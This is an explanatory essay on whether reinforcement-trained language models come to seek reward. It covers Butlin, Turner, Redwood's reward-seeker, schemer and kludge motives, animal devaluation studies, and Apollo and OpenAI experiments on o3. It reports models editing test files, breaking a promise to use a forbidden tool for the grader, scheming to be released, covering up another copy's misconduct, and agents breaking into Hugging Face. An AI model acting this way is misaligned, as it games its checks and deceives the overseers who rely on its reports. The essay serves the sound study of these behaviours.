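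Butlin's text gives some support both to counting a language model's whole reply as one output and to counting each word as an output. He treats a translation system's outputs as whole sentences, since it compares complete candidates before committing to one. But he also writes that a language system could produce one output to help with later ones if its outputs had affected its inputs in training and it had a way to evaluate sequences. Training that rewards single replies meets both conditions. Still, the model's words change only the text it is writing. It would be odd if a chatbot gained or lost its goals depending on whether we counted its words or its replies as outputs.

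Long episodes with tools are a clearer case. A coding model may read an error log, search for the faulty function, edit it and run the tests. Each command changes what the model sees next, and something other than the model determines how. The model may be rewarded only at the end of the episode, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) notes is usual in language-model training. Reading the log then earns reward only through the repair it makes possible. The closest parallel among Butlin's examples is *Monte Carlo control*, in which a system records the total reward that followed each of its choices and favors those with the highest averages. Butlin counts that as enough for agency, so a model trained on such episodes very probably has goals in his sense.

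But Butlin points out that a system trained by Monte Carlo control doesn't have to represent which situations its actions lead to, so it can have a goal in his sense without representing any outcome. He also says that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behavior to be goal-directed rather than habitual. Psychologists don't count an animal's habitual lever pressing as goal-directed, even if the habit came from reinforcement. The training record can show that a coding model has the kind of history Butlin requires, but not that the model expects anything.

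### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a reinforcement history makes reward a model's goal, even if reward seems the obvious candidate. He sees no good reason to expect training to produce *reward optimizers* by default, meaning systems that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

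Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press makes the robot do this more often by strengthening whatever in its network led to the action, such as a circuit that recognizes trash or a routine for grasping it. Later, the robot discovers that the button causes these updates and that it could press the button itself. Turner doubts that it would, because the thoughts that preceded past rewards were about trash and not the button. He thinks a reward function should be treated as a *reinforcement schedule*, the behavior analysts' term for a rule about when reinforcers arrive, rather than as a statement of the system's goal.

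Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, since evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. Selection for reward favors anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly. If the only red object is at the place where a robot earns its reward, for example, training selects equally for reaching that object.

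Turner also considers whether thoughts about reward might be strengthened early in training. He replies that if the trash is in a blue room, one could equally expect thoughts about making the wall blue to be strengthened. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the blue wall goes with reward in only one room, while thoughts about reward could help with every task. Turner grants that varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward for this reason, although it would favor interest in the tasks themselves just as much.

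In 2023 Turner added that the essay covers policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, including the usual ones for training language models. It leaves out systems such as R-Max, described by Butlin, which is designed to seek reward. R-Max learns a table of what each action leads to, then searches for the sequence of actions with the most reward. Turner also said he had not analyzed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This is a serious gap, because such a model has already read about tests, graders and reward. By his own account, a thought such as "this will score well" becomes more influential if it comes before an action that does score well. His argument shows that a system trained on reward need not seek it, but leaves open whether present models do.

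### Several motives with the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research stated this uncertainty in general terms in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They describe a model as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its behavior. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behavior that training rewards. To predict which patterns will survive, Mallen and Shlegeris ask what actions each would lead to and whether those actions would help keep that pattern in the released model.

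Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Under simplifying assumptions, three kinds of motive would do equally well:

- A *reward-seeker* tries to score well for its own sake.
- A *schemer* wants something that it can get only later, such as a world full of paperclips. It scores well in training so that the developers will release it with its aim intact.
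- A mixture of narrow drives, which the post calls a *kludge*, might include one drive to pass tests, even faulty ones, and another to please the reward model. Together they produce high scores, although no part of the system aims at reward.

All three motives would earn the same scores in training, like the two in Geodesic's toy model, so even a record of every rollout couldn't show which one the model had. Retraining with a different reward wouldn't reveal it either, because each motive could lead the model to adapt its behavior.

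The motive that the developers intended may be at a disadvantage, because a model that only wants to write good code will sometimes lose points on a faulty test that the others pass. That doesn't rule out the intended motive, since the outcome also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call *implicit priors*, meaning all influences other than the selection of behavior. They loosely compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a hypothesis starts with some probability that rises or falls as evidence comes in. The numbers below are invented.

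| Motive | Starting weight | Relative success in training | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the developers intended | 60 | 0.25 | 27% |
| A mixture of narrow drives | 25 | 1 | 45% |
| Seeking reward | 10 | 1 | 18% |
| Scheming | 5 | 1 | 9% |

Each motive's final share is its starting weight times its success in training, divided by the total of 55. The intended motive is the least successful but still ends up with a larger share than seeking reward or scheming. Training doesn't change the proportions among the other three motives, because they are equally successful.

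Nobody knows the real starting weights, and the considerations that Mallen and Shlegeris list favor different motives. Pretraining favors whatever motives a model picks up from human text, and many models probably finish training without trying some of the exploits that would have been rewarded. Simplicity may favor seeking reward or scheming, since one aim can cover every task. A counting argument favors scheming because many long-term aims would lead to it. Speed counts against scheming, since a schemer has to work out each time why a high score serves its long-term aim. If a schemer does nothing in training but get reward, the rest of its reasoning might weaken from disuse and leave a reward-seeker.

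The reward record leaves out some of the selection that shapes an AI system, because developers also test models and retrain or discard those that behave badly. This screening should remove a model that openly misbehaves whenever doing so raises its score, but it could favor one that hides its motives in order to be released.

### Where the disagreement is about words

Butlin and Turner can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward, while Turner denies that trained systems generally aim at reward. But Butlin is describing a standard for judging a system's actions, which comes from the system's history, and Turner is predicting what a system will choose. The trash robot could therefore meet Butlin's conditions and still not press the button.

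Butlin's own example of the imitator shows that much of this question is verbal. A network that copies DQN perfectly would make the same moves in every situation, including ones neither had met before, yet he would attribute goals only to the original. There may be philosophical reasons for this distinction, but nobody could use it to predict a difference in what the two will do. Multi-step reward training may still be useful evidence about an unfamiliar model, since it can teach a system to keep working toward a result through many obstacles, but the prediction then comes from what the model learned.

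Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" in another sense, to mean any part of a description of how inputs lead to outputs that helps to predict decisions. A tendency to close every bracket in a program counts as one. They don't claim that anything inside the model has the form of a motive or a belief. They point out that any behavior can be described as a collection of such motivations. Saying that a model has some is therefore uninformative unless one of them predicts its behavior across many situations better than a list of habits does.

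*Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* recommends the word "policy" for a trained network, because calling it an "agent" assumes an answer to the question under investigation. This is sensible advice for anyone reporting on a model. If a developer who prefers Butlin's usage writes that the model "was trained by rewards over long episodes, and so has goals in Butlin's sense", the second half of the sentence adds no information about the model.

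Whether a model is a reward-seeker, a schemer or a mixture of narrow drives affects what it will do. Suppose developers truthfully offer a model a high score for doing something harmful, and the model knows that accepting may keep it from being released. A pure reward-seeker should accept, while a schemer that needs to be released should refuse. A mixture of drives could do either, depending on which drives the offer triggers.

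Redwood Research describes a similar difference for a model that has to monitor another copy of itself. A model that cares only about its own reward has little reason to cover up the copy's misconduct, at least while the developers can recognize misconduct. A model that wants to stay in use might keep quiet, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw both copies. These two models could have earned identical rewards throughout training.

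In May 2026, Mallen clarified that the purpose of distinguishing motives is to predict how a model will behave after release, when the same past behavior can lead to very different conduct. He also conceded that the original account had left out how a capable model may reflect on what it wants, and how copies of it that share memories or messages may influence one another, much as culture shapes people's aims. He said this might matter more than reward. Mallen thinks current models lose coherence too easily over long stretches of work for much of this to happen yet. If it does happen, a model's motives could change after release, and even a complete training record would not show the change.

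## Testing whether a model pursues reward or was only shaped by it

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing by itself. The reinforcement history could be the same in both cases, and so could the behavior, as long as pressing produces food the rat likes. To tell the two apart, animal psychologists make the food unpleasant to the rat away from the lever, then return the rat to the lever and see whether it still presses. Researchers have begun to run related experiments on language models, but so far these have changed which behavior a model expects to be rewarded, not how much it values the reward.

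### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and occasionally gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Later, with no lever available, the experimenters let each rat eat one of the two kinds and made it ill with an injection, which put it off that food. Some rats were made ill after the pellet they had earned by pressing, and others after the free one. When the lever returned, the rats whose earned pellet had been paired with illness pressed it less than the others.

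Presses produced no food in this final test. If they had, a rat could have pressed, tasted something disgusting and pressed less afterward, which would be ordinary learning from consequences. When no food comes, a rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing produces a certain pellet and that this pellet is now disgusting. Illness alone can't explain the result, because both groups had been ill.

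This procedure is called *outcome devaluation*. Psychologists call pressing that falls after devaluation *goal-directed*, and pressing that continues a *habit*. Food reinforced the pressing in both cases, so the pressing has the same function, but only goal-directed pressing is evidence that the animal presses to get the food.

Behavior that pursues a reward can become a habit with practice. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) let some rats earn 100 sugar pellets by pressing a lever and others 500. He then paired the pellets with illness for some rats in each group, while the rest received pellets and illness at separate times. The pairing reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 pellets, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as the rats that still liked the pellets. The extra reinforcement had made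 pressing less dependent on wanting the food, so a long history of reward is poor evidence of a goal.

Overtraining doesn't always produce habits. *Shifting the Balance between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) describes five experiments that failed to induce them in people. Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular behavior is a habit rather than infer it from the amount of training.

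### The same logic for a language model

To adapt the test, a researcher has to change what a trained model expects without rewarding or penalizing the behavior being tested, then see whether the behavior changes. Keeping the model's weights fixed prevents it from learning from its scores during the test, which is easier than preventing learning in rats.

Suppose a model praises bad business plans because praise earned high ratings in training. It then learns, from a source other than the ratings, that raters now prefer candor. The model should become candid if it was trying to get high ratings, but go on praising bad plans if it was only shaped by them.

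The second kind of model is a *reward-seeker*, which acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. Meinke (2026) uses four cases to distinguish them in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

| | Reasons about what will score well | Doesn't reason about scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits a flaw in the grading | A coding model writes the expected test results into its program because it concludes that this will earn more | A game-playing system steers a boat in circles because circling earned points |
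| Does what the developers intended | A coding model leaves the tests alone because it expects the grader to notice | A coding model just solves the problem |

The two models in the bottom row may write the same program, so we can't tell them apart by the program alone. Their written reasoning might distinguish them, but it is incomplete evidence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about grading.

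Højmark's team, from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. They treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, because a model might think about graders while coding but never in casual conversation.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to change a model's belief about what the grader rewards would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward that, so what looked like loyalty to users was an attempt to get reward.

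Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document finetuning*, training models to predict thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true. One was a screencast script about graders that favor a certain coding style, and another described a company meeting at which OpenAI's leadership treated double quotation marks as a matter of values. None of the documents showed an AI model adopting the preferred style, because the trained model could have copied that behavior regardless of who preferred it.

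The claims concerned three choices in Python code: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. A developer has little reason to care which option is used, and neither makes the answer more correct.

An early version of the experiment failed because it changed the model's beliefs about only one party at a time. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might follow a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

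So the researchers set the grader against another party and trained two copies of each model.

| | Grader prefers | Users prefer |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Second copy | Loops | Comprehensions |

They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

gap = share of answers with comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second copy.

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, a model that follows users has a negative one, and a model that ignores both has a gap near zero, however often it uses comprehensions in general. About 4,600 documents covered each party's preferences, so the amount of text favored neither.

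When averaging over several styles and tasks, the researchers converted each share p to *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. On this scale, the same change in percentage points counts for more when a style is already very common or very rare. A rise from 50 to 59 percent is 0.36, while a rise from 90 to 99 percent is 2.40 because it cuts the exceptions from 10 percent to 1 percent.

### Checks on models with known targets

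A method that found reward-seeking in every model would be useless. To check that the method didn't do this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. For each version, they had the model work through files in which the three parties' wishes conflicted, kept the episodes in which it sided with the chosen party, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim. They then trained the model to imitate the edited episodes.

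On short Python problems, the contrastive test correctly identified the party each version was trained to please every time. When the version trained to please the grader had to choose between the grader and users, the gap for comprehensions was 81 points. The test also worked on three other kinds of coding task for the versions trained to please the grader or leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on those tasks.

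Højmark and colleagues attribute the result to that version of the model rather than to the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and training had moved it toward users, but not quite enough to reverse the preference. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes a small gap in favor of the grader hard to interpret. One party's documents might also be more believable than another's. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence, because both versions read the same documents.

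Another weakness of the check is that the three versions learned their loyalties from fairly few examples. The researchers suspect that this taught them surface patterns rather than deep preferences. A test that detects an imitated loyalty may not detect one that developed through long reward training.

### The grader's influence during o3's training

For the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from a single OpenAI training run, the reinforcement learning that developed o3's capabilities, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, leadership and European law) and two opposite sets of preferences per pairing.

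The researchers tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Four were the same as before: short problems, longer programming exercises, coding combined with a moral dilemma, and a task in which the model had to promise not to use a certain tool. In the other ten, the model had to make a decision, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or switch off a monitor, and act on it by writing a little Python. In this part of the study, they scored only the style of the code.

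Averaged over all 14, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps in pairings without the grader, such as users against European law, changed comparatively little, if at all. These pairings are a useful control because their gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had merely become better at recalling documents.

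The increase was clear for the short problems and the promise task. It was smaller for the programming exercises and the moral dilemmas, and in some pairings the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The researchers also added the ten other evaluations because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The average is therefore weaker evidence about routine programming than the number of evaluations might suggest.

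### Breaking a promise for the grader

A preference for double quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, a supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool, but the model could complete the coding task only by using it.

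| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it had read about the grader. Even when it kept its promise, it was following the grader, because the leadership in that condition wanted the task done. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

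The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading those in which the grader rewards completion, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The large change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because both mention honesty and promises so often. The 40 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate what the early model would do without the documents, and only the comparison between the two sets is informative.

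Each percentage comes from about 300 answers, and the published error bars don't account for variation between training runs. If the model were trained again, the 78-point gap would be unlikely to disappear, but the early checkpoint's 16-point gap might.

In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalled a document in which the leadership treats every broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't do the task, then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail, and would mark the answer as a failure. It promised not to use the tool and then used it. The transcript shows a model predicting how the grader would respond to an action and taking that prediction into account when choosing. Højmark and colleagues chose it for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

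### Models trained to exploit tests

If the contrastive gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research supplied two such models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Both had learned during reinforcement learning to edit the test files instead of solving the coding problems.

| Model | Average gap before this training | Average gap after it |
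|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python problems, averaged over the grader's three rivals. The gap grew in most other comparisons, although for Kimi it was sometimes smaller or negative in the promise task. Redwood's staff had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b took up reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with its larger increase. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than that one behavior.

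The experiment doesn't show that the exploits caused the increase, because each cheating model had also received more reinforcement learning than the original it was compared with. A third copy, trained for just as long on the same problems but with tests it couldn't edit, would separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training.

### How far the finding extends

The o3 result comes from a single training run. A course project by vigji, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), did not reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or training on the documents may not have taught the model the invented facts they contained. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn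 that a negative result with a new model may only mean that the recipe was poor. In their experiments, models could sometimes state the invented facts when asked directly but failed to recall them while working.

Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, nonetheless considers today's models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He cites the incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded such a break-in, he argues, so the agents must have been pursuing a high score and worked out that breaking in might help. His explanation fits the incident, but training could also have reinforced more general habits, such as getting past obstacles and searching widely for useful files, which could have carried over without any interest in scores. The break-in alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and Olmo is a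 reason to test each model before calling it a reward-seeker.

A more capable future model might also notice that some of its beliefs about its grader look planted, and defeat the test by hiding its preferences. Training on documents makes the planted belief harder to spot than a sentence in the prompt, and the researchers found no clear case in which a model doubted it.

### From beliefs about reward to the value of reward

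The contrastive test resembles moving a rat's food from the left lever to the right one and letting the rat learn of the change without pressing either. If the rat then goes to the right lever, it has learned which action produces food and can use that knowledge. Devaluation instead tests whether the rat presses because it wants the food. Psychologists usually look for evidence that an action depends on both the knowledge and the desire before they call it goal-directed.

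The difference matters because following the grader could itself be a habit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives a simple example of how such a habit might arise. It trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the paper varied how often the suggestion was right. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. Their answers changed with the suggestion, but we don't need to suppose that they wanted anything from the person who made the suggestion. Following suggestions had often led to correct answers, which earned reward.

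Information about a grader might work in the same way. If o3 often found a grading script or a list of criteria during training and scored well when it complied, reward would have reinforced compliance with anything that looked like a grader's criteria. The finished model could then follow whatever it had read about the grader, as in the 87 and 9 percent results, without valuing the score. This explanation still involves beliefs about the grader, so the behavior counts as reward-seeking on Højmark's definition, but it would not show that the model wants reward.

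A true devaluation test would leave those beliefs alone and reduce the value of a high score. A researcher can't make a model ill, but could train the two copies with opposite beliefs on choices unrelated to code. For example, the copies might see pairs of short texts, each labeled with a grader's score, and earn reward for picking the text with the lower score. As a control, another pair of copies would learn to pick the lower of two temperatures, just as Adams and Dickinson devalued the free pellets for some of their rats. The researcher would check that the first pair also avoided high scores in new situations, then give all four copies ordinary coding tasks without any reward.

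With invented numbers, the possible results would be as follows.

| Training before the coding test | Gap if the model follows the grader to get high scores | Gap if following the grader is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to avoid high scores | 10 points | 80 points |
| Learned to avoid high temperatures | 80 points | 80 points |

The test should measure a neutral style choice, such as which quotation marks the model uses, rather than success at the task. Training a model to prefer low scores might teach it to do everything badly, which would look like a loss of interest in reward. But generally bad work wouldn't explain why the model stopped using the quotation marks the grader rewarded. The training might still have changed the coding answers directly through shared weights, without affecting any preference, so a researcher would want to repeat the experiment with a different way of devaluing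 the score.

The contrastive test doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. An alternative test, using documents which state that the developers now discard this grader's scores, could help answer that question. A model that wants high scores only to avoid being retrained would no longer have a reason to seek them, while one that wants the score itself would still try to get it. But a model that wants to impress whoever reads its work might also keep trying, so this test would still leave several possible motives.

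Looking inside the model could also provide evidence about whether it represents the grader at all. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal signals that distinguished tasks with easily exploited grading from other tasks. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. That is good evidence that the representation helped produce the original behavior, but it doesn't establish whether the model valued the reward.

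### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Adams's rats became less goal-directed with more training, while o3 became more responsive to beliefs about its grader. The two experiments measured different things, but the variety of the training might also matter. The rats performed one action for one kind of food, while a language model practices many kinds of tasks, and even Turner granted that such variety might strengthen thoughts about reward.

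The toy model of transfer in *Physics of RL* gives conditions under which this would happen. It divides rollouts into those where the system reasons about reward and those where it approaches the task directly, and uses four kinds of quantities to describe training.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Prior propensity | How often the system reasons about reward on a task before training |
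| Conditional skills | How much reward it earns when it reasons about reward, and when it doesn't |
| Learnabilities | How quickly the propensity and the two skills change with training |
| Transfer | How much training on one task changes them on another |

The advantage formula shows how the first two interact. Suppose a share p of rollouts involve reasoning about reward and earn s on average, while the others earn h. The average reward is ps + (1 − p)h, so the gradient on the logit for reasoning about reward is

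p(1 − p)(s − h).

Reasoning about reward therefore becomes more common only while it earns more reward than the direct approach, and it does so slowly if it starts out rare. If p is 1 percent, s is 0.8 and h is 0.5, the gradient is about 0.003. If p is 50 percent instead, the gradient is 0.075, about 25 times as large.

Meanwhile, the direct approach gets 99 percent of the practice. If it improves fast enough, h catches up with s, and reasoning about reward stops spreading while it is still rare. On a single task, reward-seeking wins either by starting ahead and staying there long enough to take over, or by starting level and improving much faster.

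Training on more tasks can favor reward-seeking if reasoning about reward transfers between tasks better than direct skills do. Suppose there are 100 similar tasks, and each update to reasoning about reward on one task has a tenth of its effect on each of the others. This reasoning then spreads on each task as if its updates were 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as large. If only a hundredth of each update to direct skills carries over, they improve only 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times as fast. With enough tasks, reward-seeking can win out over direct skills even from a very low starting point.

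The toy model predicts that each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the number of tasks needed for it to win out is multiplied by roughly the same factor. The prediction held in simulations where the tasks varied in difficulty and similarity. The model assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills.

Either assumption could be wrong. Predicting a grader may add little for a system that already knows how to do the task, and one reader of the essay objected that a system would have no reason to spend effort on such reasoning if it depended on the direct skill anyway. Direct skills can also be general. Arithmetic, as the same reader pointed out, helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The toy model also assumes that practice at one approach never improves the other, which its author thinks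 is probably unrealistic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, later gave a more formal treatment. Their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on real language models. It predicts that if the total amount of training stays the same, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. This is partly because each task-specific skill gets less practice. If ten thousand updates are spread evenly over a thousand tasks instead of ten, each task gets ten updates instead of a thousand, while a general strategy can still benefit from all ten thousand.

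The o3 results don't test this prediction, because the four checkpoints differ in how much training they received, not in how varied it was. A direct test would be to train several copies of one checkpoint, some on a few tasks and others on many, with the same total number of rollouts, and compare their contrastive gaps. *Physics of RL* suggests starting with small models in which a researcher can set in advance the advantage of reasoning about reward, and fine-tuning them to reason that way often enough that a short run would show whether it spreads.
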